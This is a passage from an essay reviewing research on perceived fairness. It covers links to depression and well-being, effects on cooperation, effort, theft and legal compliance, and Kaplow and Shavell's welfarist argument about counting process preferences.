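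The paper's most awkward result, reported in its discussion of limitations, is that every association disappeared when the researchers included self-reported depression in the analysis. They take this as a sign that prescriptions do track mental illness. Adjusting for depression should remove the link if unfair processes make people depressed and depression leads to a prescription. But it would also remove the link if depressed workers both rated their workplace harshly and later went to a doctor. Using register data avoids relying on workers' own reports of their health, which low mood could bias, but the fairness ratings are still open to that bias.

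### When low mood comes first

There is direct evidence that depression can lower fairness ratings. In *Work Gets Unfair for the Depressed* (2011), Lang, Bliese and colleagues studied three military samples and found that soldiers' depressive symptoms predicted how fair they later rated their organisation, but their fairness ratings did not predict later symptoms. A 2018 Swedish study by Constanze Eib and colleagues found effects in both directions.

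A similar pattern appears in young people. In *Long-Term Associations of Justice Sensitivity, Rejection Sensitivity, and Depressive Symptoms*, researchers questioned 1,665 children and adolescents twice, one to two years apart. Those with more depressive symptoms at first later reported more anger and brooding over injustices to themselves. They did not become more sensitive to injustices to others, and sensitivity to injustice did not predict later depression. The study measured how strongly young people react to unfairness, not how much of it they experience, but such a reaction could plausibly affect how fair people say their boss is.

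The most demanding test of the direction of the effect is *Are there bidirectional relationships between psychosocial work characteristics and depressive symptoms?* (Åhlin, LaMontagne and Magnusson Hanson, 2019). It used four rounds of the same Swedish survey as Persson and colleagues, from 2010 to 2016, with 3,947 participants. In a conventional analysis, as in earlier research, unfair process predicted depression two years later and depression predicted unfair process.

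They then compared each person with themselves at other times. This removes the influence of anything stable about a person, including genes, childhood, personality and habits in filling in questionnaires. Both two-year effects disappeared. The estimated effect of process ratings on later depression was 0.00, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.05, which is narrow enough to suggest that any effect is close to zero. The estimated effect of depression on later process ratings was −0.01.

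The one remaining association was between perceived fairness and depressive symptoms. When people rated the process one standard deviation fairer than they usually did, their symptoms were 0.09 standard deviations lower, or roughly half a point on a scale from 0 to 24.

Åhlin and colleagues consider this consistent with a short-term effect of working conditions on mood. They say they found no evidence of reverse causation, but that holds only for the two-year gap. When people answer both questions on the same day, an unfair decision last week may have lowered their mood, or a low mood may have made the decision seem less fair. The method also can't detect harm that builds up slowly over many years, but it suggests that much of what conventional studies attribute to unfair process comes from stable differences between people.

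### Asking the whole work unit

Colleagues' ratings should help show whether a depressed employee is right to call her workplace unfair. Grynderup, Mors and colleagues (2013), in *Work-unit measures of organisational justice and risk of depression*, applied this idea to 4,237 Danish public employees in 378 work units, none of whom was depressed at the start. The researchers gave everyone in a unit the same fairness score, the unit's average, so one person's low mood could shift it only a little.

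Two years later, 3,047 employees took part again, and those who reported severe symptoms had a psychiatric interview. The interviews identified 58 new cases of depression. Employees in units with low ratings for process had 2.5 times the odds of becoming depressed, and those in units with low ratings for respectful treatment had 3.1 times the odds.

This is the best observational evidence of harm, because neither the fairness score nor the diagnosis depends much on how the employee fills in a form. But there were only 58 cases, and the 95% interval for process runs from 1.06 to 5.88, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. I expect a larger study would find a smaller effect, given the odds ratios of 1.4 to 1.9 elsewhere.

 

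Yokouchi and Hashimoto (2019), in *Association Between Deviation of Fairness Perceptions from Group Average*, made a similar comparison in a one-time survey of 8,701 Japanese workers. Each extra point in a worker's own rating of how fair the process was, on a scale from 1 to 5, was associated with half the odds of serious psychological distress. An extra point in the group's average rating was also associated with about half the odds (odds ratio 0.51, interval 0.24 to 1.07), but this was not statistically significant. The group's average rating of respectful treatment was significantly associated with lower odds of distress (odds ratio 0.54, interval 0.31 to 0.94).

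The groups were also cruder than the Danish ones because the researchers didn't know who worked with whom. They grouped people by company, age, sex and type of job, so two people in a group might never have had the same manager.

### Unfairness or just a bad job?

Colleagues can agree that a workplace is unfair and still be depressed about something else, such as the workload. Researchers usually try to isolate the effect of unfairness by adjusting for other working conditions. Siegrist and Wege report that in five of the seven earlier studies of disrespectful treatment, it was still associated with mental health after such adjustment. In a later Finnish study, employees who rated process and treatment as fair were less likely to get a disability pension for depression, but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for job pressure, control, effort and reward.

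Adjusting for other working conditions can also remove part of the effect of unfairness. *Psychosocial work environment as a dynamic network* surveyed 10,892 employees up to four times between 2000 and 2012. Ratings of process and respectful treatment were among the best predictors of how employees later rated their other working conditions. If an unfair manager hands out work badly, the resulting heavy workload is part of the harm, and adjusting for workload hides it. The Finnish result could therefore mean either that unfairness has no effect or that it has an effect through workload and reward.

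The same difficulty arises in research on discrimination outside work. Resnicow and colleagues surveyed 2,238 adults in Michigan only once, and compared those who felt unfairly treated most often with those who felt so least often.

| Ever diagnosed with | Odds ratio | After adjusting for everyday discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depression | 2.93 | 1.89 |
| High blood pressure | 1.49 | 1.22 (not significant) |
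| Heart disease | 1.31 (not significant) | 0.87 (not significant) |
| Cancer | 1.14 (not significant) | 0.78 (not significant) |
| Diabetes | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.84 (not significant) |

Everyday discrimination here means experiences such as getting less respect than other people. These experiences are themselves unfair treatment, so the right-hand column shows what is left of the feeling of unfairness after accounting for them, not the effect of unfairness with an unrelated factor removed. The survey also compared how people felt at the time with illnesses diagnosed at any point in their lives, so many of the illnesses must have come before the feeling.

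### Courts, pay and life satisfaction

Life satisfaction is a broader measure than depression, and the evidence on it is mostly weaker. In 2010 and 2011, the European Social Survey asked people in 14 high-income countries how satisfied they were with their lives and how often they thought courts were biased. People who trusted the courts to be impartial were more satisfied, after adjustment for health, employment and how well they could live on their income. This pattern did not hold among those with the worst opinion of the courts, perhaps because there were few of them.

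This evidence is about process, but few respondents can have gone through the process they were judging. Contented people may simply think better of their country's institutions.

The same survey asked employees whether their pay was appropriate, and those who said it wasn't were less satisfied with life. Researchers also used age, education, occupation and employer to predict what each employee should earn, so that they didn't have to rely on employees' opinions. Employees who earned less than predicted were less satisfied, but those who earned more were no more satisfied than others. Underpayment seemed to matter more to people who distrusted the courts, but this finding is fragile because it appeared for only one of the survey's four questions about courts.

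Jule Adriaans's 2023 analysis of a later round of the survey found that both people who felt underpaid and people who felt overpaid were less satisfied with their lives. This suggests that "unfair" is not just what people call a result they dislike, because someone who cared only about money would not mind being overpaid.

In a 2013 analysis of World Values Survey data from 1990 to 2008, Christian Bjørnskov and colleagues looked at beliefs about how a whole society distributes income. People who thought that incomes came about fairly reported greater well-being, wanted less equalisation of incomes and tolerated inequality better. Here too, people reported both their beliefs and their well-being in the same interview.

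### The Swiss test of procedural utility

None of these surveys can isolate procedural utility, the well-being people get from the process itself, because people who face a better process usually get better results too. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer got around this problem by studying Switzerland, where the 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a referendum or propose a law. Foreign residents live under the same laws, pay the same taxes and use the same public services as citizens of their canton, but they can't vote.

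Frey and Stutzer analysed interviews with more than 6,000 residents and found that people in cantons with stronger democratic rights were more satisfied with their lives. The association was about three times as large for citizens as for foreigners. If direct democracy made people happier only by producing better policies, both groups should benefit about equally. Frey and Stutzer attributed the difference to procedural utility, meaning that citizens also benefit from having a say in itself.

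The comparison accounts well for anything that makes a canton pleasant for everybody. It accounts less well for policies that suit citizens better than foreigners, which are to be expected when only citizens vote. If such policies exist, some of the extra satisfaction comes from better results. Foreigners also choose where to live, and those who settle in one canton may differ from those in another.

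The underlying association is also in doubt. In 2008 David Dorn and colleagues used a different Swiss survey and found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction after accounting for cultural differences such as language. French-speaking and German-speaking cantons differ in many ways besides their democratic rights. If direct democracy doesn't raise satisfaction, the gap between citizens and foreigners is hard to interpret.

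### Experiments with unfair pay

Random assignment solves most of these problems. Researchers can't randomly assign people to unfair bosses for ten years, but they can for an hour. Falk, Kosse and colleagues (2016), in *Unfair Pay and Health*, had male students in Bonn count zeros on sheets of paper for 25 minutes, earning up to €3 a sheet. Another student, who had done no work, then decided how to split the money. A separate group of 45 students said what split they would consider fair.

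On average, workers earned €20.93 but received €9.53, while the outside students thought €13.64 was fair. No worker received more than the fair amount. The researchers recorded heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, which falls under stress. The further a worker's pay fell short of the fair amount, the more his heart-rate variability had dropped 15 minutes after he learned his pay.

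The main analysis covers only 30 workers, and a quarter of an hour of stress is very different from heart disease. The outside students also set one fair amount for each level of earnings, so among workers who earned the same total, a less fair payment was always a smaller one. The experiment therefore shows that stingy pay is stressful, but not whether the stress came from unfairness or disappointment. To separate the two, some workers would have to get the same low pay from a random draw.

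Falk and colleagues followed this up using a large, repeated survey of the same German households. People who considered their pay unfair reported worse general health and more heart disease, but not more cancer. This is some evidence against shared-method bias, since people who complain about everything ought to report more cancer too. It also fits the idea that stress links perceived unfairness to poor health. Resnicow and colleagues found no significant association with heart disease in Michigan, though their estimate was too imprecise to contradict the German one.

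In an experiment published in 2012, David Card and colleagues told a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed their co-workers' salaries, then surveyed the staff a few days later. Among employees who earned less than was typical for their department and occupation, those told about the site were less satisfied with their pay and jobs and more inclined to look for another job, even though the experiment had not changed their pay. Telling higher earners about the site did not make them more satisfied.

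Nobody's salary had changed, so a change in pay can't explain the drop in satisfaction, and neither can prior mood or a bad job. But learning that one earns less than a colleague can hurt because it seems unfair or because it makes one feel lower in status, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Job satisfaction is also very different from health.

Jerald Greenberg came closer to testing treatment separately from pay. His 2006 study followed 467 nurses at four hospitals, two of which had changed their pay policy in a way that cut nurses' pay. Greenberg had supervisors at one of these two hospitals, and at one of the others, trained to treat staff with more respect and explain decisions better. Nurses whose pay was cut slept worse, but those with trained supervisors had less insomnia, both just after the training and six months later. With only four hospitals, some other difference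 between them could explain the result, and the nurses reported their own sleep. Still, nurses whose pay had already been cut slept better after their supervisors were trained to treat them better.

### Cause and size

The evidence that unfairness harms well-being is strongest for pay, at least over minutes or days. For respectful treatment, the studies of Danish work units and Greenberg's nurses both suggest an effect on well-being, and it would be surprising if both were wrong. The evidence is weakest for formal process. In the Danish study, units with low ratings for process had more depression, but in Åhlin and colleagues' study the effect after two years was zero. None of the long-term studies of process held constant the outcomes people received.

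The best estimate of the link between process and mood within the same person is probably 0.09 standard deviations. The same analysis gave 0.20 for the demands of the job and 0.25 for an imbalance between effort and reward, so process seems to matter less than how hard people work and what they get for it. In the Swedish prescription data, people who had rated the process as unfair at least once were more likely to start antidepressants than those who never had, by one or two in every hundred over about two and a half years. If unfairness caused this difference, it would add only a little to any one person's risk but a lot of illness across a whole workforce.

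A housing office could test procedural utility more directly than any of these studies. It could allocate every flat by the same lottery, invite a random half of the applicants to watch the draw, and send the others only a letter with the result. Everyone would have the same chance of a flat, so if losing applicants who watched the draw slept better a month later than those who got the letter, the difference would have to come from the process.

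## Does perceived fairness change how people behave towards others and towards institutions?

People who think a process was fair are more likely to cooperate afterwards and to accept a decision that goes against them. Experiments provide good evidence of this for cooperation between strangers. Employees put in less effort and leave their jobs sooner when they think their pay is unfair. The evidence that fair treatment by the police makes people obey the law is much weaker.

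Many studies in this field don't measure behaviour. An unsuccessful applicant for a flat might tell a researcher that he accepts the decision or that he won't appeal, but a study measures his behaviour only if it records whether he actually appeals. He could resent the decision bitterly and still not appeal because he can't afford a lawyer, or say that he accepts it and then change his mind.

### Cooperation after a coin toss

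In *Procedural fairness facilitates cooperative behavior by enhancing cooperative expectations*, Sun, Molenmaker and colleagues (2022) set up a situation similar to the two housing offices. They told Chinese students that a stranger would divide 10 yuan with them using one of two sealed envelopes. The stranger could toss a coin to choose the envelope or simply pick one. Neither method favoured anyone, because neither person knew what division each envelope contained. Even so, students in the first experiment rated the coin toss 4.02 out of 5 for fairness and the personal pick 2.42. There was no real choice, and a computer randomly determined which method each student was told the stranger had used.

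The students then played six rounds of the chicken game for real money. Each player chooses whether to cooperate, and both get the worst result if neither does. A player does best by refusing while the other cooperates, but someone who expects the other to refuse does better by cooperating. In the first experiment, with 104 students, the opponent was the stranger who had chosen the method. In the second, with 108, the opponent was someone who had not been involved.

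| Opponent in the game | Rounds of cooperation after the coin toss | After the personal pick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person who chose the method | 4.35 | 2.60 |
| Somebody uninvolved | 4.69 | 2.93 |

The first result might only mean that students distrusted a person who wanted to pick the envelope himself, but that can't explain the second result, where the opponent had picked nothing.

Sun and colleagues think a fair process makes people expect more cooperation from others. Students expected more of it after the coin toss, and this statistically accounted for 42% of the effect in the first experiment and 49% in the second. They seem to have returned the goodwill they expected rather than taken advantage of it, since a selfish player who expects cooperation in the chicken game does best by refusing to cooperate. In the second experiment, though, they reported their expectations only after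 playing, so some may have adjusted them to fit what they had done.

The effect is large, more than one standard deviation in both experiments, but it is probably smaller in ordinary life. The students rated the fairness of the method just before they played, so fairness was fresh in their minds. Neither experiment had a group that skipped the envelopes, so they can't show whether the coin toss made people more cooperative or the personal pick made them less so.

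Having a say may have a similar effect, but perhaps not on everyone. Brockner, De Cremer and colleagues (2005), in *The influence of interdependent self-construal on procedural fairness effects*, had 79 Dutch students play members of a company board. The board's leader either asked for a student's opinion on whom to hire or declined to ask. Each student then decided how many of 300 points to put into a common fund. Students who saw themselves as closely tied to other people contributed more when they had a say, but having a say made no significant difference among the rest.

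This is closer to a stated intention than to behaviour, because the points were imaginary and the students took part for course credit. The leader was also going to share out the fund, so students whose leader had asked for their opinion may simply have expected a better share.

### A rule that people vote for

If the way people adopt a rule affects whether they follow it, the same rule should work better when they have voted for it. This is hard to test outside the laboratory because groups that vote for a rule probably differ from groups that don't. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, found a way to avoid this problem.

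In one experiment, 276 American students in groups of four played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. If both players cooperated, each got 50 points, and if both defected, each got 40. A player who defected while the other cooperated got 60 and left the other with 10. After ten rounds, the students voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator, which would cut the 60 points to 48. A computer then chose at random whether to count a group's votes. If it didn't count them, it chose at random whether to impose the fine.

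This made it possible to compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their group had chosen it. These are the percentages who cooperated in the first round under the fine.

| How the student voted | Group voted in the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |

Among students who wanted the fine, it worked much better when the group had chosen it. Among those who had voted against it, the group's choice made no difference at first but increased cooperation in some of the later rounds, partly because they kept meeting partners who cooperated. Overall, cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that voted for the fine than in groups that voted it down. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute 36 points to the fine itself, 14 to the group having chosen it, and only 4 to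 differences between the students in the groups.

People also learn from a successful vote that others in their group want to cooperate. To test whether this explained the effect, the experimenters ran more sessions in which the computer imposed the fine but some students learned that at least two people in their group had voted for it. Among supporters of the fine who knew this, 62.5% cooperated, well below the 82% who did so when their group's vote brought in the fine. By this estimate, knowing that others voted for the fine accounts for only about a fifth of the effect.

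The vote may have helped people to coordinate. Even with the fine, a player gains by cooperating only if the other player is at least 94% likely to cooperate too, so a little doubt is enough to discourage cooperation. A shared decision may remove some of that doubt in a way that information about other people's votes doesn't.

A later result fits this explanation. In *The democracy effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2024) found the voting effect again when they reanalysed the original data with a new method, but not in a new experiment. They explain in an earlier version of the paper that the new experiment used a work task in which nobody's pay depended on anyone else's effort. Participants therefore had nothing to coordinate. This is only one null result, but it is a reason not to assume that voting for a rule always makes people more willing to follow it.

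The 2010 experiment shows that a process can change behaviour even when the incentives are the same. It does not show that perceived fairness was the reason, because nobody asked the students whether they thought the process was fair.

### Effort and quitting

In the best field experiment on fairness and effort, *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality*, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2018) employed Indian manufacturing workers for a month and randomly varied whether they earned the same as the people they worked beside. The 2016 working paper describes the set-up. The 378 workers sat in units of three, and everyone in a unit made the same product, such as rope or brooms, on their own. They earned a flat wage for each day they came to work. In some units all three earned the same, while in others the most productive worker earned the most and the least productive the least. The steps between these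 wages were less than 5%.

The experimenters could therefore compare two workers with the same wage and productivity rank, one of whom had better-paid colleagues. Unequal pay cut output by 0.45 standard deviations and attendance by 18 percentage points when it was hard to see how much colleagues produced. It had no detectable effect when workers could easily see that their better-paid colleagues produced more.

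This suggests that the workers objected to unfairness rather than to inequality itself. The employer ranked workers by productivity in all the unequal units, so the rule was equally accurate in each, but the units differed in how easily workers could check it. An office that decides by a sound rule may therefore gain little goodwill unless people can see that the rule is sound.

Unequal pay also harmed cooperation. On the last day, each unit built a tower and earned more for a taller one. Units with unequal pay built towers that were 17% shorter on average. In a puzzle game, workers from these units did 28% worse when they played with someone from their own unit than with a stranger. They had no trouble cooperating with strangers, so the unfairness seems to have damaged particular relationships. Sun and colleagues, in contrast, found that the effect spread to people who weren't involved.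 The results may differ because people who work beside a better-paid colleague for a month come to resent that colleague in particular.

Even the better-paid workers came to work less often in the unequal units. They had no reason to think they were underpaid, so Breza and colleagues suspect that the atmosphere had become unpleasant. This makes it hard to say how much of the total effect comes from workers feeling that they themselves were treated unfairly.

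Dube, Giuliano and Leonard (2019), in *Fairness and Frictions*, studied actual departures from a large American retailer. According to the 2018 working paper, when the federal minimum wage rose in 1996 and 1997, the firm grouped workers into 15-cent bands by their old wage and raised everyone in a band to the same new wage. Two workers whose old wages differed by one cent could end up 10 cents apart, or about 2% of the average wage, only because they were on different sides of a boundary.

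Workers left sooner when their colleagues got larger raises than they did. The median worker left about nine months after the raise, and an extra 10 cents in colleagues' average raise shortened that time by about a month. The effect came from colleagues who earned more. When everyone got a similar raise, the size of the raise had no clear effect on when they left.

Colleagues' raises at this firm didn't predict anyone's future pay, and a worker who took them as a sign of what she herself would earn later should have been more likely to stay. Dube and colleagues conclude that workers cared about fairness. However, envy or lost status would produce the same departures, and the payroll data don't include workers' opinions.

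If the reason was fairness, the workers weren't using the criteria psychologists use to judge whether a process is fair. The formula was consistent and impartial, because it applied the same rule to every worker in the country and left managers no room for favouritism. But it separated people for no good reason, and people may find an arbitrary result hard to accept even when the rule behind it is impartial.

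Fehr and Wu consider it largely settled that people will act on their concern for fairness even when it leaves them worse off. They think the open questions are mostly about how this works in real institutions. For example, researchers don't know enough about whom people compare themselves with, which results they regard as fair, or which procedures they accept as legitimate. The same people may also behave differently under different arrangements. Competition can make people who care about fairness act as if they were selfish, while the power to punish free-riders can help them keep others cooperating. Most of the workplace evidence in their review is about pay, so it is stronger evidence for the general claim that perceived unfairness changes behaviour than for any claim about process.

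### Theft after a pay cut

In 1990, well before his study of nurses' sleep, Jerald Greenberg published a similar comparison of theft at three American factories owned by the same company. The company cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two factories and left it unchanged at the third. At one factory, managers explained at length why the cut was necessary, expressed regret and answered questions. At the other, they announced it briefly with little explanation. Greenberg estimated theft from the stock that went missing.

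Theft rose at both factories where pay fell, but much more at the one with the brief announcement. Theft fell back when the company restored normal pay. Both factories had the same pay cut, so the amount of money lost can't explain the difference in theft. But only one factory got each kind of announcement, so anything else that happened at either factory during those ten weeks could have affected the result.

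*An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) describes a later laboratory experiment in which Greenberg gave participants fair or unfair pay for clerical work. He separately varied how valid the method of measuring their performance was and how considerately the experimenter treated them, then measured how much money they stole. Participants stole the most when unfair pay was combined with either a less valid method or less considerate treatment. This evidence is more convincing than a survey in which employees say how loyal they feel, because theft costs the victim money and people tend to hide it.

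### Process and outcome together

Greenberg's laboratory result fits a pattern that Brockner and Wiesenfeld found in their review of 45 samples. A fair process usually mattered most when the outcome was bad, and people cared more about the outcome when the process was unfair. The samples included employees facing layoffs, pay freezes, smoking bans and drug tests, and people who had won or lost at arbitration. The pattern also appeared in Germany, Hong Kong and the Netherlands.

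This matters to institutions because the people who get bad outcomes are the ones they need to persuade. The person who gets the flat will move in whatever she thinks of the official, but someone who is turned down has to decide whether to appeal, complain or give up.

The review's table lists only studies in which the interaction was statistically significant for at least one major measure, so it doesn't show how often researchers looked for the pattern and failed to find it. Brockner and Wiesenfeld chose not to pool the results because the studies measured such different things, so there is no estimate of the interaction's average size. Many of the measures were attitudes, such as commitment or trust, or intentions, such as wanting to leave. The few kinds of behaviour measured included theft and work performance.

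The pattern could also arise if people who have just got what they wanted already give the top score on every question, which leaves no room for a fair process to raise it. This explanation works better for ratings than for theft, although well-paid participants may also have stolen so little that a fairer process could hardly reduce it.

The one exception was that the pattern sometimes reversed when researchers asked people how they felt about themselves. This makes sense if an unfair process gives losers an excuse. An applicant rejected in a rigged competition can blame the employer, but one rejected in a fair competition may have to conclude that he wasn't good enough.

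### Accepting an award or going to trial

Court-ordered arbitration, such as New Jersey's, is non-binding, so either side can reject the arbitrator's award and go to trial. Whether they do so is a better measure of acceptance than most.

*Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution* (Lind, Kulik and colleagues, 1993) studied individuals and companies in federal court cases of this kind. According to MacCoun, litigants' decisions to accept the award were linked more strongly to how fair they judged the process to be (a standardised path coefficient of .47) than to the size of the award (.20). The coefficient measures the strength of a link in standard deviations, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. Companies also relied heavily on fairness judgments, although one might expect their decisions to be more about money.

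This doesn't show that process matters more than twice as much as outcome, because Lind and colleagues found that much or all of the influence of people's views of the outcome ran through their judgments of the process. If litigants with poor awards decided that the hearing had been unfair and then rejected the award, that rejection would count largely as an effect of process. The dollar amount is also a rough guide to how well a litigant did, since $10,000 is a better result for a plaintiff with a weak claim than for one with a strong claim. But fairness judgments also predicted acceptance better than litigants' own ratings of the award did, so the rough dollar measure doesn't fully explain why process was the stronger predictor.

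Accepting or rejecting the award is actual behaviour with consequences. But nobody randomly assigned litigants to fair and unfair hearings, and generally agreeable people might both praise the hearing and accept the result.

MacCoun describes similar evidence on lawsuits against employers. In 2000, Lind and other colleagues published interviews with 996 people who had lost their jobs. Whether people sued correlated most strongly with how the employer had treated them when dismissing them, more than with the money they could expect to win or how the employer had treated them over their whole career. Interviews four months later suggested that poor treatment led to lawsuits more than lawsuits led people to remember poor treatment. The researchers estimated that honest and respectful treatment would have saved employers $13,200 per dismissal.

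Other researchers studied audio recordings of American doctors with their patients, so they didn't have to rely on anyone's memory. Primary care doctors who had never been sued by a patient spent more time with patients, explained more and encouraged them to talk more than those who had been sued. However, being sued may also make doctors more guarded with later patients. The recordings showed no such difference among surgeons, perhaps because patients judge surgeons more by the result of the operation.

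### Police and obedience to the law

The police need people to accept individual decisions and to obey the law afterwards, when no officer is present. Tom Tyler has argued since 1990 that people obey the law more readily if they think the authorities act fairly, because fair treatment makes the law seem legitimate.

A survey of Californians by Tyler and Yuen Huo shows why acceptance should be separated from compliance. MacCoun reports path coefficients for people who had dealt with the police or courts.

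| What people thought of the encounter | Link with accepting the decision | Link with compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The authority was trustworthy | .46 | .12 |
| The treatment was fair | .32 | .06 |
| The outcome was fair | .09 | .07 |

Trust and fair treatment were strongly linked to acceptance but only weakly to compliance. Tyler and Huo suggest that people may comply because they fear punishment, whatever they think of the officer. That is plausible, but it also means that findings about acceptance are a poor guide to whether people will obey.

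Other studies found stronger links. In Tyler's survey of Chicago residents, people's views of the police and courts predicted their later compliance better than their earlier compliance predicted their later views. In Milwaukee, suspects in domestic violence cases who thought the police had acted unfairly were more likely to be violent again, and perceived unfairness predicted later violence better than arrest did. The Milwaukee researchers randomly assigned arrests but not perceived fairness, so the link may have another cause. For example, a man with a violent temper may be more likely both to accuse the police of unfairness and to attack his partner again.

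In a 2017 review, *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance*, Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep accepted that people who think the police are fair tend to report obeying the law more, but doubted that anyone had shown that perceived fairness causes the obedience. Upbringing, neighbourhood and character could affect both. People who break the law also have more unpleasant encounters with the police, which may lower their opinion of them. To show that fairer policing reduces crime, researchers would need to change what officers do and then measure how people actually behave, and few had attempted both.

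Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues tested the first part in Queensland, Australia. They randomly assigned half of 60 roadside operations for random breath testing to use a script. Officers using it told drivers that the stops were random, explained why the tests mattered, asked for drivers' views and thanked them. Officers at the other operations carried out the usual brief test. Drivers then received a questionnaire to post back.

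Drivers who had heard the script had a higher opinion of the police. But the difference in satisfaction was only 0.18 standard deviations, and the difference in self-reported compliance was 0.07. About 13% of drivers returned the questionnaire, so the results may not hold for the rest. The questionnaire also did not measure whether people later drove drunk.

Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford ran a similar trial with Scottish road police in the winter of 2013 to 2014, with worse results. Drivers stopped under the new approach were less satisfied and trusted the officers who stopped them less than drivers in the comparison group did. The trial didn't improve people's general view of the police either. MacQueen and Bradford later blamed poor communication with the officers, who were going through a reorganisation and felt unfairly treated themselves. If that is right, the trial is better evidence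 of how hard it is to produce fair treatment by instruction than of what fair treatment does. The result still matters to any police force that hopes to copy Queensland, since it would also have to rely on ordinary officers.

In a trial published in 2022, David Weisburd and colleagues chose 120 small, high-crime areas in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. In half of the areas, the officers on patrol had received 40 hours of training in fair treatment. Observers found that these officers treated people more fairly. The trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests, and recorded crime in their areas was 14% lower than in the other areas.

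This is the best evidence that training officers in fair treatment can reduce crime, but it is poor evidence that the training works by changing people's perceptions. Residents of the areas with trained officers were less likely than other residents to think the police harassed people or used unnecessary force. However, they didn't rate the police as significantly fairer or more legitimate, which are the views that should lead to obedience according to Tyler's theory. Many residents may never have met the officers, so a survey of people whom the police had stopped might have found larger differences. The trial also involved only 28 officers, and the trained ones may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how they spent their time on patrol.

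A police force might still have good reason to adopt the training, since fewer arrests and less crime are both desirable. But those benefits would come from what officers do, and may not depend on whether residents come to see the police as fair.

### When people are certain of the right result

People may not accept a result they consider morally wrong, even if they regard the process as fair. The psychologist Linda Skitka calls a firm moral conviction about what the result must be a "moral mandate". In an experiment MacCoun describes, Skitka and a colleague varied whether a defendant got a proper trial. This affected how participants judged the verdict when the case was ambiguous, but when they had separate evidence of the defendant's innocence, they considered a conviction unfair however good the trial had been.

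Skitka found something similar in people's reactions to decisions by the Supreme Court and legislatures. When a decision threatened a deeply held moral belief, that belief predicted acceptance of the decision better than people's view of the process did. Both studies measured opinions, so they don't show that a fair process also fails to prevent protest or disobedience in such cases.

MacCoun finds the result puzzling because people in court presumably feel strongly about their own cases, yet still respond to how the court treats them. One possible explanation is that people can want to win without being certain that the other result would be wrong. A driver suing over an accident may care a great deal about the money and still admit that somebody neutral should decide who was at fault, whereas someone who knows that a defendant is innocent has nothing to learn from the trial.

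The two applicants for the flat are more like the driver. Their claims are equal, so neither has good grounds to insist that only one result is right, and a fair toss may settle the matter. But if the loser knows that the winner lied about being homeless, he could agree that the official tossed the coin perfectly and still deny that the other man should have the flat.

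## Should process preferences count because they are part of people's welfare?

If a rejected applicant is better off losing a coin toss than being rejected on an official's whim, that is a reason to use the coin. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, of Harvard Law School, defend a general theory of how to judge laws that supports this reasoning. Under their theory, people's feelings about a process count, but its fairness matters only through its effects on well-being.

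The argument for counting process preferences has three premises:

1. Governments should judge policies only by how they affect people's well-being. This is welfarism.
2. A person's well-being includes whatever matters to that person.
3. How an authority reaches a decision matters to people.

It follows that process preferences count, each for as much as it matters to the person who has it.

Kaplow and Shavell (2001) defend the first premise in *Fairness versus Welfare*. Their welfarist may give extra weight to people who are badly off, provided that she looks only at how well off everybody is, so the view doesn't require governments to simply maximise wealth. The second premise is clearest in *Fairness Versus Welfare* (2003), a later essay in which they answer critics. They count the enjoyment some people get from art, nature or fine wine as part of welfare, and they also count the satisfaction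 some people get from knowing that vicious criminals get what they deserve. They think researchers should use surveys and experiments to measure how strong such a "taste for fairness" is, and that the analyst's own opinion of it is irrelevant.

The third premise is a matter of fact. It is fairly secure, although the measured effects of process on mood are small.

The first premise is stronger than this argument needs. If well-being is one of several things that matter, process preferences still count for something, so someone who believes in rights can accept the conclusion too. The word "only" matters for a different question, whether fairness should count for anything beyond people's taste for it.

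### Why fairness gets no weight of its own

According to the Pareto principle, one policy is better than another if it leaves everyone better off. In *The Conflict between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (1999) argue that anyone who gives fairness independent weight must sometimes reject this principle.

Their main example is a symmetric case, in which all drivers are alike and each is as likely to injure someone as to be injured. Under a negligence rule, drivers pay for the harm they cause only if they were careless. Under strict liability, they pay either way. An analyst thinks the negligence rule is fairer because it spares blameless drivers, and she gives that fairness a weight of 5 points of well-being.

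| | Negligence rule | Strict liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each driver's well-being at first | 100 | 90 |
| Each driver's well-being after legal costs rise | 88 | 90 |
| The analyst's score after legal costs rise | 93 | 90 |

At first the analyst and the drivers all favour the negligence rule. Then establishing who was careless becomes more expensive, and each driver's well-being under that rule falls to 88. Every driver would now be better off under strict liability, but the analyst still chooses negligence. A smaller weight doesn't remove the problem. With a weight of 1, she would still choose negligence if well-being under that rule were 89.5.

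Kaplow and Shavell apply the same reasoning to the right to sue. If everyone is equally likely to be a plaintiff or a defendant, and lawsuits cost more than they are worth in deterrence and compensation, everyone is better off without the right. An analyst who insists on the right then harms even the future plaintiffs she wants to protect.

Counting a taste for fairness doesn't lead to this result. If the drivers themselves liked sparing the blameless, their well-being of 88 would already include that satisfaction, and they would still be better off at 90.

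Kaplow and Shavell admit that real policies almost never make everyone better or worse off. They think the symmetric case, where everyone really is in the same position, matters because several famous moral tests depend on it. The Golden Rule, Kant's categorical imperative and the "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing their own position, all involve imagining ourselves in other people's places. A principle that fails in the symmetric case would fail these tests.

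But a symmetric case may be a poor test of fairness. Farber (2003), in *What (If Anything) Can Economics Say About Equity?*, asks why fairness couldn't matter only when people are treated unequally. If every driver will cause one accident and suffer another, nobody gains at anybody else's expense. In the housing office, one applicant gets the flat and the other doesn't. Kaplow and Shavell would presumably reply that the applicants' positions were also the same before the decision. That reply works only if the case should be judged by people's positions before the decision.

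As a compromise, Richard Craswell proposed following fairness except when doing so would make everyone worse off. Kaplow and Shavell object that tiny changes would then have enormous effects. Suppose an unfair rule does each person $1,000 worth of harm but also pays each of them a fraction of a cent more than $1,000. Craswell's compromise would ignore the unfairness in that case, but count it in full if one person received exactly $1,000.

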